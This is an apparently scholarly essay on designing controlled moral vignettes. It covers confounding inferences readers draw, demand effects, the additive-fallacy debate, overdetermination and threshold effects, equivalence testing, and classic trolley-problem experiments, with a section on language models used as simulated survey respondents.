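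Dafoe and colleagues predicted such inferences by modeling the reader as a "realistic Bayesian". This reader knows roughly which attributes go together in the real world and updates by the rules of probability, so will expect whatever usually accompanies democracy. Such inferences make an induced principle harder to test, because readers who know that reliance and harm usually go together will infer one from the other, even in a minimal pair written to separate them.

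To test the model, Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans one of three versions of the scenario. The basic version described only the type of government. The second added the country's military strength, trade and alliances, and varied these at random. The third included a chance event: an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army seizes power, or the president survives and the country stays a democracy. Some readers also saw a line asking them to treat the situation as a general one.

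Everyone then answered questions about ten background facts, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and alliances. Most of the questions were about the situation ten years earlier, so that readers would not treat the answers as results of the type of government.

In the basic version, the "democracy" and "not a democracy" groups held different beliefs about all ten facts, in the direction the model predicted. Asking people to think in general terms did not help. Stating the details narrowed the gaps on trade and alliances, and on the closely related topics of investment and joint military exercises. Large gaps remained on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The assassination story worked best by far, and it balanced beliefs about trade and alliances better than stating those details did.

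Readers in every version were less willing to attack a democracy, so the original conclusion held. A failure of information equivalence therefore does not prove a result wrong, but in this case nobody could have known the conclusion held without running the extra versions.

Another of their experiments, about a dispute between China and the United States in the East China Sea, is closer to a moral case because it involves harm and intent. In the basic design, one version added that China had shot down an American military plane, and readers of that version thought China's military intentions were more hostile. In a second design, a Chinese plane made dangerous passes around the American one, and the two either collided or nearly did. The harm still varied, but the two groups held similar beliefs about hostile intent.

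### What readers add to moral cases

People also infer the size of a harm from the intent behind it. Moyer's *A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment* (2016) describes an experiment in which people estimated the cost of damage that actually totaled $2,862. Those who thought the act was accidental estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought it was deliberate estimated $5,120. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, the effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate.

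Stating a person's motive can raise or lower how harmful readers think an act is. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* describes an experiment with Black and White participants in which the average harm rating was 4.49 when the person had a bad intention, 2.99 when the vignette didn't mention intention, and 2.32 when the intention was good.

An edit can change verdicts even when judges don't care about the edited feature, because they may infer other facts from it. Suppose judges care only about harm, and say "wrong" 80% of the time when they believe the harm was serious and 20% of the time otherwise. The vignette does not mention the harm. If adding "he meant to" raises the share of judges who assume serious harm from 30% to 60%, the share who say "wrong" rises from 38% to 56%.

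| Version | Assume serious harm | Say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 30% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% |
| "He meant to" | 60% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% |

The experimenter would find an 18-point effect of intent among judges who do not care about intent, and even the most careful wording would not remove it.

Making the victim a relative also invites many inferences. In one version of the footbridge dilemma in *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, the large man whom "you" could push in front of the train is "your relative". Readers may then assume a duty to protect him, a history of affection, and other relatives who will never forgive the push. Some might picture an elderly uncle, or suppose that he would agree to the sacrifice if asked. We cannot tell from a difference in ratings which of these assumptions caused it.

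Readers also doubt facts that a vignette states. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, asked 84 people to judge 18 dilemmas and then estimate how likely each outcome was. The dilemmas said that the outcomes "will" happen, but participants rated killing the one as certain to save the five in only 13.6% of cases. The table gives the averages for the two best-known dilemmas. The row on lives saved is calculated from those averages and assumes that the five live or die together.

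| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Five survive if the agent acts | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| The one dies if the agent acts | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| Five die if the agent does nothing | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| The one survives if the agent does nothing | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Net lives saved by acting, on average | about 2.5 | about 1.4 |
| Thought acting was morally better | 55% | 24% |

Both dilemmas are supposed to offer a net saving of four lives, but readers estimate that pushing the man saves little more than half as many as diverting the trolley. An experimenter who compares the two to measure the effect of using one's own hands is therefore also comparing a fairly reliable rescue with a doubtful one. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) had already reported the same kind of difference in a pair of dilemmas modelled on these two.

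Across the 18 dilemmas, a rise of one standard deviation in the estimated chance of saving the five was associated with about twice the odds of endorsing the killing. The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas remained after Shou and colleagues accounted for all four estimates, so the estimates explain only part of the difference.

In a second study, 272 people read eight dilemmas that described the outcomes with either "will" or "100%". The numerical wording raised endorsement from 35.5% to 43.3% for the footbridge and from 78.3% to 82.1% for the switch. It did not significantly narrow the gap between the two types of dilemma. Perhaps doubt about the outcome explains little of that gap, or perhaps "100%" did not convince readers either. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, give some reason to suspect that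 readers were not convinced. In seven studies with 968 participants, people substituted their own probability estimates even when the scenario explicitly stated the outcome.

### Part of the consideration, or a confounder?

Some of the inferences readers draw from an edit don't spoil the test. If a friend was counting on a lift, readers may infer that he missed his flight, and missing a flight is one of the ways reliance matters. Dafoe and colleagues define the background as whatever the feature would not affect in the real world. A useful check is to imagine changing the feature in the actual case and ask whether the inferred fact would change with it. If it would, the fact is part of how the consideration works; otherwise, it is a confounder.

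| Edit | What a reader may infer | Would the feature bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| The friend was counting on the lift | He missed his flight | Yes |
| The friend was counting on the lift | Peter had promised very solemnly | No, the promise came first |
| He meant to break the window | The damage was worse | Often, since people who try to do damage tend to do more |
| He meant to break the window | The two men had an old feud | No, the feud came first |
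| The victim is your relative | You owe him protection | Yes, on most views of family |
| The victim is your relative | He is old | No |

How to handle the rows marked "yes" then depends on the wording of the principle. If the test is whether reliance matters by any route, readers should be allowed to infer the missed flight, but a test of whether reliance matters in its own right has to rule out that inference, as the airport vignette does.

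Dafoe and colleagues warn that holding a consequence fixed can itself change what readers assume. Suppose both versions say that the window only cracked, so that the harm is equal. This needs no explanation if the man did not mean to break it, but if he did, readers may conclude that he lost his nerve at the last moment, which counts in his favour.

Beliefs about harm can also result from the verdict. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* attributes the inflated estimates entirely to participants' motivation to blame. Ames and Fiske later developed ways to measure that motivation directly, instead of inferring it from judgments of blame, in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*. If people first want to blame the man and then see more damage, the damage estimate results from their judgment, and subtracting its apparent effect would remove part of the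 real effect of intent.

Shou and colleagues checked for this in four of their dilemmas by adding a third option that was plainly better than either killing the one or letting the five die, such as a ventilation lockdown that stops toxic fumes from spreading. Participants with this option did not need to justify a choice between the other two. Their probability estimates did not differ significantly from those of participants without it, which suggests that the doubts about the footbridge came before the verdicts.

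### What an experimenter can do about it

The usual remedy is to state the background, but this works only for the stated facts and closely related ones, as with the trade and alliance details. Dafoe and colleagues found the same limit when they repeated a study of racial discrimination that compared welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of each applicant as a good or bad worker made most beliefs about work history and criminal record similar across the names. Beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

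An experimenter also cannot state everything. Long vignettes tire readers, and some combinations are hard to believe, such as a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Adding a detail can even make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that placing the imaginary country in the Middle East would widen the gap in beliefs about its religion, because the negative correlation between democracy and a Muslim majority is stronger there than in the world as a whole.

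A chance event inside the story works better, because readers cannot infer anything from the feature if luck determined it. The tomato vignette already does this for harm. Rain or drought decides whether the plants live, so readers learn nothing about Ana's character if they die. Chance could also decide whether Peter's friend relies on him. The friend would have booked a taxi as well, and in only one version would a computer fault at the taxi firm cancel the booking that night, leaving him dependent on Peter.

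It is much harder to let luck determine a person's intent in a vignette, because intentions reveal character, and a story in which someone comes to mean harm by accident is barely about intent.

Readers also have to think the odds were the same in both versions. In an experiment on subsidised childcare, Dafoe and colleagues told readers that the firm allocated places by lottery and that they had or had not won one. This reduced the differences in what the two groups believed about the firm but did not remove them. They suggest that readers who were told they had lost may have assumed there were only a few places, while those told they had won assumed there were many. Stating the odds might have reduced the remaining differences.

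Such designs also narrow the conclusion, since the effect of democracy in countries where a single assassination could lead to a coup may not hold in stable democracies such as Belgium. The event may also affect readers in other ways, such as by creating sympathy for a president who has survived an attack. To check this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a second story in which the target is a dictator whose death brings democracy. The effect of the assassination on support for war reversed, as it should if the type of government is what matters, and the estimated effect of democracy was similar to that in the first story.

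In any design, the experimenter can ask readers what they assumed. Dafoe and colleagues call these questions placebo tests, but "balance checks" is a clearer name because the questions are unrelated to placebo edits. The best questions ask about facts that readers might infer from the edit, that could affect the verdict, and that the feature would not cause in reality. For the window, "Had the two men quarrelled before?" meets all three criteria, while "How much did the repair cost?" fails the third.

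Readers may also miss the edited feature itself. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other believe that the man meant to break the window, the edit changed that belief in 60% of readers, and a 30-point gap in verdicts implies a 50-point effect among them (30 / 0.6). This calculation is valid only if the edit changed nothing else that affects verdicts.

Experimenters can also vary background facts such as the feud at random, as in a factorial vignette, but this balances only the facts that the vignettes mention. Dafoe and colleagues class the conjoint method as an elaborate form of stating details, which likewise does not control what readers assume about unmentioned facts.

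### Attention and guessing the hypothesis

An edit can change how much readers think about a feature as well as what they believe. Psychologists use the term focalism for the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in view. "The friend was counting on the lift" draws attention to his expectations, which a reader might otherwise never have considered. Most people also assume that a short story mentions things because they matter.

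Mentioning the feature in both versions solves part of this problem. "Was counting on" and "had forgotten about" both draw attention to what the friend expected, so the versions don't differ in whether they raise the subject. Both groups will still think about his expectations more than readers of an ordinary account of the morning would, so the measured effect may be too large, as tends to happen with any vignette that mentions few features.

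When one judge sees both versions, the sentence that differs stands out, and the judge may guess the hypothesis. Social scientists worry that participants then help to confirm it, which they call an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by telling people the hypothesis outright. They repeated five earlier designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One was the democracy experiment, and the others concerned:

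- a rally by a white supremacist group, with or without an emphasis on free speech
- a choice of news stories from politically friendly or unfriendly outlets
- a welfare claimant who was unlucky or lazy
- a job applicant with a stereotypically Black or white name

Before the experiment, some respondents got a hint about its purpose and others got an explicit statement of it. In the second survey, different groups heard opposite predictions. The quantity of interest was the treatment effect among people who knew the hypothesis minus the effect among people who had heard nothing about it.

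Without being told the hypothesis, 33% of respondents picked the right one from a list. Stating it explicitly raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, but the treatment effects hardly changed. The one borderline result went against the hypothesis and did not recur in the next survey.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents 25 cents to answer as the researchers hoped. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the effect grew by 14 points in the democracy experiment and by about five in the welfare experiment. In samples from a commercial survey company, where people were less attentive, even payment made no detectable difference. So some respondents can produce a demand effect, but apparently don't unless someone pays them.

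Mummolo and Peterson measured how respondents who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment unaided behaved in the next. The effect was six points larger among them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if demand caused all of that difference, it would inflate a typical effect by only two or three points.

These results are reassuring for moral vignettes that each judge sees once, but they are weaker evidence about pairs shown side by side. Only the news experiment showed the same person two options. It found no consistent demand effect, but it asked people to choose between stories, not to judge two versions of one act. When judges see both versions, their wish to be consistent could also hide a real effect.

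### When language models stand in for respondents

Researchers increasingly give vignettes to language models that play the part of a person. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found the same failure of information equivalence in a pricing experiment with GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and put the same question to 991 people.

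As the price rose, people bought less, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in unstated details, it paired a higher current price with a higher previous price, more expensive competing products and a later expiry date. Those are sensible guesses about a real shop, but they are confounders in an experiment that is supposed to change only the price.

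Adding details about the customer helped at first. But when the prompt fixed the competing price for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought if the price was no higher than the competitor's and otherwise refused, an extreme form of focalism. In a separate test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of characteristics from 14 to 30 in twelve stages, and the model's error fell and then rose.

They trace the problem to ambiguous prompts, which can be read as two questions with different correct answers. "The product is priced at $5. Do you buy it?" could be about what happens when somebody sets the price to $5, or about what happens in shops where the price is $5. In causal inference, these are written *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)) and *P*(*Y* | *D*). Even a perfect model can't answer both correctly with one reply.

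Their solution is to reveal the design in the prompt, which now says that the price is random, gives its range, and explains that the customer does not know this. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between simulated and real purchase rates fell from 53 points to 40, which is still very large. Fine-tuning the model on survey data reduced the gap to 11 points when the prompts revealed the design and 13 when they did not.

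However, the two prompts are not a clean minimal pair, because the model plays a customer in the original and an expert who predicts customers in the new one. Some of the improvement may come from this change of role.

This remedy suits a researcher who wants to predict human verdicts, but not one who wants to know what drives the model's own verdicts, because describing the design would reveal the hypothesis to the judge. The second researcher can instead run balance checks, asking in a fresh conversation how much damage the man did or whether the neighbours had quarrelled.

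Google DeepMind researchers have since developed that kind of check for simulated people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, gave models a person's age and sex, then a treatment, such as a leading statement before a political question. They also asked about things that the treatment could not have changed in a real person, such as race or citizenship. They measured the gap between the two sets of answers by the total variation distance,

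TVD = ½ Σ | *P*₁(*z*) − *P*₀(*z*) |

where *P*₁(*z*) and *P*₀(*z*) are the shares giving answer *z* under the two treatments. If 50% of simulated people call themselves citizens under one treatment and 70% under the other, the distance is 0.2. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so a researcher should also compare two runs of the same treatment.

Lin and colleagues found that changing the treatment also substantially changed the simulated person in most of the models they tested, which they call user drift. Specifying general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse. Specifying facts relevant to the treatment and the question usually reduced it, and the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds before settling.

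Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found a case where that remedy can fail. They changed traits of a simulated user, such as attitude to risk, and measured the effect on unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. When the prompt stated a colour preference, the choice moved by more than 15 points in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When the prompt said the user had no preference, the choice moved by that much in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model.

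In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels shifted the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points, even when the models correctly reported having no colour preference. If story details have a similar effect, a model told that "the two men had no history" may still judge as though they did, even if it answers correctly when asked about their history.

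## What can be concluded when considerations interact or overlap?

A minimal pair tests a feature in one story, but an induced principle covers many. Even if the two versions change only what readers believe about that feature, whether the result carries over to other stories depends on how considerations combine. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, often using Rachels's pair of drowning cases.

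### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, gave the name "contrast arguments" to arguments like Rachels's, which compare two cases that differ in one factor and draw a general conclusion about that factor. Perrett (1996), in *Killing, Letting Die and the Bare Difference Argument*, defends an argument of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Smith drowns his cousin and Jones lets his cousin drown. The cases are otherwise alike.
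2. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
3. If a factor matters morally, any two cases that differ only in that factor will differ in moral status.
4. Therefore the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, in these cases or any others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that step 3 depends on an "Additive Assumption", on which an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. In a sum, a factor always changes the total by the same amount, so one pair is enough to measure its effect everywhere. Kagan asked why the rule should be addition and not, say, multiplication. If killing made an act's other faults count 50% more, it would raise a score of 40 to 60 but leave zero at zero.

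He also pointed out that somebody could produce an equally good pair with the opposite result. One candidate is a case by the philosopher Graham Oddie, which Hill discusses in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. A runaway trolley with one passenger is about to hit an empty trolley, and the crash will kill the passenger. You can do nothing, or you can divert the trolley into a brick wall, which will also kill him. Diverting it seems worse, although Oddie thinks the two are equivalent and tried to explain the reaction away. If step 3 is sound, the drownings prove that killing is no worse than letting die, and the trolley case proves that it is worse. So either step 3 or one of the verdicts is wrong.

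Hill thinks one of the verdicts must be wrong, and that the mistake lies in the verdicts about pairs in which luck is prominent. His opponent Kopeikin uses cases in which only a coin toss separates the killer from the man who lets his victim die, and finds no moral difference between them. Hill replies that prominent luck makes different acts look alike, as when two equally drunk drivers drive onto the kerb and only one of them hits a family. If so, a coin-toss pair would produce a verdict of "no difference" whether or not killing is worse than letting die.

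Letting chance decide the tested feature stops readers from inferring other facts, but if Hill is right, it may also shrink the effect. His evidence is philosophers' reports of their own intuitions, and the effect of democracy on support for war persisted in the assassination story. An experimenter who gets a null result from a chance design should still test the pair without the chance event before accepting that result.

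The verdicts on the drownings and the trolley could also both be right, because killing might matter in one context and not in the other. The philosopher Frances Kamm calls this possibility the Principle of Contextual Interaction. Warren Quinn's account of killing and letting die suggests where to look for such an interaction. He thought that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but that the two may be equally bad when nothing justifies them. In his comparison, the police need less justification than private citizens to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

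Quinn's view predicts no difference between Smith and Jones, because neither has any justification, but it does predict a difference when the death would save several other people. An experimenter could test both predictions by crossing killing and letting die with the number of lives saved.

### Features that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. On his view, known as holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to that person, but not if you discover that the lender stole it from a library. Dancy thinks the lender then has no claim at all, rather than a claim that the library's outweighs.

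Reliance may work the same way. If Peter stays in bed instead of driving his friend to the airport, his friend's reliance probably counts against him. If he had promised to drive a getaway car, the robbers' reliance might count for nothing, and some judges might even think better of him for letting them down.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) illustrates a reversal with the view, which Brown and Oddie attribute to Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. The values below are Brown's.

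| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If half the people in an experiment's vignettes were virtuous, the average effect of happiness would be zero, even though happiness changes the value of every life.

Dancy and other particularists take holism to show that morality does not depend on general principles. Their opponents reply that a principle can include its own exceptions. In *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) accepts that holism may be true and treats moral principles as "hedged". An induced principle about reliance could also be hedged, so that reliance counts against breaking a promise unless the promise was to do something wrong. The exception is a separate claim and needs its own minimal pairs, some with innocent promises and some with criminal ones.

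### Do pairs need additivity?

Brown thinks Kagan and his opponents have been too loose about what "additive" means. The naive version holds that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*)

This formula contradicts the view attributed to Kant, because it would require happiness to add the same amount to every life. It is also absurd regardless of that view, because it implies that *v* is zero for every fact. If *Y* is the same fact as *X*, then "*X* and *Y*" is just *X*, so the formula gives *v*(*X*) = 2*v*(*X*), which is possible only if *v*(*X*) is zero.

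The naive formula fails because it counts whatever *X* and *Y* have in common twice. Brown's corrected formula counts it once:

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*)

He proves that the corrected formula places no limits on the values of complete cases, because for any such values one can calculate values for the parts that add up correctly. For the four lives in the table, the smallest parts are facts that rule out exactly one kind of life. By Brown's method, ruling out the virtuous happy life is worth −2, the virtuous unhappy life 0, the vicious unhappy life 2 and the vicious happy life 4. A virtuous happy life rules out the other three, so its value is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, as in the table.

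Proper additivity is therefore compatible with happiness helping in one case and hurting in another, and it does not support step 3. Contrast arguments need naive additivity, so Brown suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for the error Kagan found in them.

Brown gets his parts by working backwards from the totals, so someone might object that the parts don't explain anything. He replies that he is only discussing whether the numbers add up, and that the explanatory view is implausible. But an induced principle is supposed to explain verdicts, and judges are unlikely to weigh a fact such as "this is not a virtuous happy life", so experimenters are better off measuring whether the named consideration has the same effect in several contexts.

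Keeling (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* that adding up reasons also fails for yes-or-no conclusions. In the model he criticizes, each factor has a weight *w* and a value *x*, which is 1 if the factor is present and −1 if it is absent. You ought to act if the sum of *wx* over all factors is above zero or, in another version, at least zero.

Sometimes either of two factors is enough. A witness asked whether she saw at least one of two defendants enter the bank should say "yes" if she saw either. Sometimes both are needed, as when she is asked whether she saw both defendants. When exactly one factor is present, the sum is either *w*₁ − *w*₂ or *w*₂ − *w*₁. These are opposites, so they cannot both be above zero or both be below zero. Representing cases where either factor is enough would require both sums to be above zero in the first version of the model, and representing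 cases where both factors are needed would require both to be below zero in the second. Each version can therefore represent only one of the two kinds of case.

Adding a constant to the sum would let the additive model represent both rules, with a positive constant for "either is enough" and a negative one for "both are needed". But Keeling finds nothing in our deliberation that the constant could stand for. Scoring an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 also fails, because the model can then never represent "both are needed". He concludes that we should reject the additive model.

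His dilemma is less damaging to a model of how people judge vignettes, because it applies only when all the other considerations in a case balance out, and in most stories they don't. Suppose two considerations each add 10 points of wrongness, and a judge says "wrong" when the total is above 12. In a story whose other features add 5 points, either consideration is enough, since 5 + 10 = 15. In a story whose other features subtract 5 points, one consideration brings the total to only 5, so both are needed. The weights are the same in both stories, so this difference is not evidence of an interaction.

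A reversal is much stronger evidence. Keeling borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but the two together are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat more bearable. Someone might then run on a cool dry day but not a cool wet one, and on a hot wet day but not a hot dry one. No fixed weight for rain can produce both changes in the verdict, whatever constant we add. Defenders of the additive model can answer that the basic reason is discomfort, to which heat and rain both contribute. That may save the model, but the principle "rain counts against running" would still be wrong about hot days.

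Contrast cases therefore support a weaker claim than the one Kagan attacked. If the pair is clean and verdicts reliably differ, the feature matters at least in that story, and this conclusion doesn't assume that considerations add up. It is enough to refute the claim that the feature never matters. The size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, may differ in another story.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

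A pair is harder to interpret when its two verdicts are the same. Suppose Ben sells his neighbour a car, and judges call the sale wrong exactly when Ben lied about the brakes, the car was stolen, or both.

| | Car stolen | Car not stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Ben lied | 100% say "wrong" | 100% say "wrong" |
| Ben did not lie | 100% say "wrong" | 0% say "wrong" |
| Effect of the lie | 0 points | 100 points |

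When Ben lied and the car was stolen, the verdict on the sale is overdetermined. Either consideration is enough to produce it, so removing only one changes nothing. An experimenter who edited only such cases, removing one consideration at a time, would conclude that people mind neither the lie nor the theft, even though these two considerations account for every verdict.

The average effect of the lie (its AMCE) is 100 points multiplied by the share of cases in which the car is not stolen. It is 50 points if half the cars are stolen and 10 points if 90% are, although the judges' rule is the same. The effect is also harder to detect when more cars are stolen. Even with no chance flips, a coin-toss test needs six flips in the same direction to reach the usual 5% level. On average, that takes 12 pairs if half the cars are stolen and 60 pairs if 90% are. People who describe somebody's bad behaviour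 often mention several faults, so real collections of cases may be closer to the 90% mixture.

Editing in both directions helps, because adding a feature and removing it can give different answers:

| Judges' rule | Add the lie to a case with neither fault | Remove the lie from a case with both |
|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough | Verdict changes | No change |
| Both faults are needed | No change | Verdict changes |

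An experimenter also needs to remove considerations together, and can use the other principles on an induced list to choose which ones to try. A story with ten listed considerations has 1,024 combinations, but 22 versions cover the main ones: the original, ten versions that each lack one consideration, one that lacks all ten, and ten that each include only one. If judges still say "wrong" when all ten are removed, something that is not on the list is affecting them.

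Testing these 22 versions can still fail to reveal some rules. If an act is wrong whenever it has any two of three faults, the verdict stays the same when one fault is removed from the full case or added to the empty case. To detect such a rule, the experimenter then has to change two faults at a time.

Overdetermination can also look like holism. When the car is stolen, the lie may still count in full but have no visible effect because everyone already says "wrong". Or the theft may make the lie irrelevant, as the theft of the library book cancelled the reason to return it to the lender. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot distinguish these explanations, but ratings can. If judges rate selling a stolen car 5 out of 7 for wrongness and selling it with a lie 6 out of 7, the lie still counts.

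### Thresholds and ceilings

A consideration may also be too weak to change a verdict by itself. Suppose each judge has an internal score for how wrong an act is and says "wrong" when the score is above 50. The score varies randomly from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 10, and the tested consideration always adds 5 points.

| Average score without the consideration | Average score with it | "Wrong" without it | "Wrong" with it | Difference |
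|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 52.5 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 60 | 65 | 84% | 93% | 9 points |
| 80 | 85 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 0.1 points |

The consideration has the same weight in every row, but it changes a fifth of the verdicts in the first row and hardly any in the last. Experimenters who use yes-or-no verdicts should therefore include base cases near the threshold, such as those that 30% to 70% of judges call wrong in a pilot. They should collect new verdicts on these cases for the test, because some will have fallen in that range by chance. They should also include ordinary cases, since using only close cases would overstate how often the consideration changes a verdict.

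A graded scale would show the 5-point difference in all three rows if judges reported their scores accurately. But if a story already averages 6.8 out of 7, an added fault can raise its average by at most 0.2, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. The drownings may have this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Trammell objected in 1975 that our intuitions about them may not be sensitive enough to register a difference between killing and letting die.

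A different question can sometimes avoid the ceiling. Kamm asks what we could do to each man if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, which suggests that the cases differ. Many readers will find her verdict less obvious than Rachels's, and the answers may reflect what each man owes the child instead of how wrong his conduct was.

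Interactions are also harder to interpret in graded ratings, as Birnbaum (1974) explains in discussing experiments by the psychologist Norman Anderson. Anderson had people rate a person described by several adjectives, which he varied in a factorial design. If each adjective adds a fixed amount to the impression and people report that impression evenly on the scale, the ratings should show no interactions. For most of Anderson's 12 participants, the ratings roughly fitted this pattern. An interaction would have had at least three possible explanations: the adjectives might change meaning in combination, people might combine them in some way other than adding, or they might use the scale unevenly.

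The same doubt applies to the story of Ana and the tomatoes, where harm added 40 points to the share of "wrong" verdicts when she forgot and 60 when she decided not to bother. In log-odds, the two effects are closer, at 2.2 and 3.0, and some other scale would make them equal. But no rescaling that keeps the verdicts in the same order can remove a reversal, so an experimenter who finds one can be more confident that the considerations really interact.

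### Testing for no effect

A nonsignificant difference is a weak reason to reject a principle, because a small experiment will often miss a real effect. An equivalence test is stricter. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. In a common version, the experimenter then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect and calls the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

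The earlier test of reliance had 100 pairs, with nine flips in each direction. The estimated effect was exactly zero, but the 90% interval ran from about −7 to +7 points, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect of 5 points. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would just fit inside the 5-point margin. But estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the experimenter would need about 620 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing if reliance has no effect.

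The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any effect can pass as negligible if the margin is made wide enough afterwards. Even a margin chosen in advance can mislead when the test averages over contexts. Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs about Ben's lie, and the car is stolen in 90 of them. The verdict flips only in the other ten, always in the same direction, which gives an average effect of 10 points and a 90% interval from about 5 to 15. With a margin of 15 points, the lie would narrowly pass as negligible, although it changed every verdict when the car was not stolen.

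Reporting the two contexts separately avoids this mistake. In the 90 cases with a stolen car, no verdicts flipped, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the true flip rate there is below about 3.3%. All ten verdicts flipped in the other cases, which would happen by chance about once in 500 experiments if the lie had no effect. The experimenter should also choose the contexts in advance, because someone who checks 20 unrelated contexts at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect for a consideration that does nothing.

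## Which considerations have controlled vignettes shown to drive moral verdicts?

Psychologists used controlled vignettes to test moral principles long before language models could write such principles. Much of their evidence comes from stories in which one person's death would save several others. Philosophers had already proposed principles for these stories, so psychologists could test them the way an experimenter would test an induced principle, by writing pairs of stories that differ only in the feature named in the principle.

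### Turning a train and pushing a man

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested the principle of double effect, under which causing harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means of doing it. They collected verdicts through a website from about 5,000 people, most of them American, in 120 countries.

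In their first pair, Denise can turn a runaway train away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Frank can stop the train by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge in front of it. The researchers counted only each person's first verdict, which left 2,646 people for this pair. Of those who judged Denise's act, 89% called it permissible, compared with 11% for Frank's.

The principle of double effect predicts this gap, but Hauser and colleagues point out that at least two other principles do too. Frank creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Frank also touches his victim. The pair therefore can't show which of these principles matters.

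The second pair controls for the two rival explanations. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a loop, which rejoins the main track before the five people. On Ned's loop, a man's body will stop the train. On Oscar's, a heavy object will stop it, and a man standing in front of the object will die as a side effect. Ned and Oscar both redirect an existing threat by throwing a switch, and the same number of people die in each case. Of 2,612 people, 56% thought Ned's act was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was. The gap appeared in every group large enough to test, including men and women, Catholics and people with no religion, and those who had and had not studied moral philosophy.

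The double effect therefore accounts for 16 points in a clean pair, while the gap between Denise and Frank, the famous pair, is 78 points. The rest must come from the other differences between those two cases, or from how those differences combine.

When the same person judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think that people who read the two similar cases together felt pressure to answer consistently. They later wrote to people who had judged only one case, and whose verdict was consistent with allowing Oscar's act but not Ned's, and asked them to judge the other. After an average gap of 20 weeks, 33% of the 207 who replied allowed Oscar's act but not Ned's. The two groups were selected differently, but the difference in percentages suggests that showing everyone both cases in one session would have hidden most of the effect.

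The researchers also asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it gave any factual difference between the cases, even a morally trivial one, as the reason for the verdicts. For Denise and Frank, they set aside 267 of 597 explanations because they were blank or added facts to the story. Of the remaining 330, 70% were insufficient. Some people cited a gut feeling. Others counted lives in one case and said that killing is wrong in the other, without saying why the two cases needed different rules. For Ned and Oscar, only 3 of 23 usable explanations were sufficient.

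### Eighteen matched pairs

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used the same website to test three principles on 332 people. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, and had every participant rate every scenario on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible.

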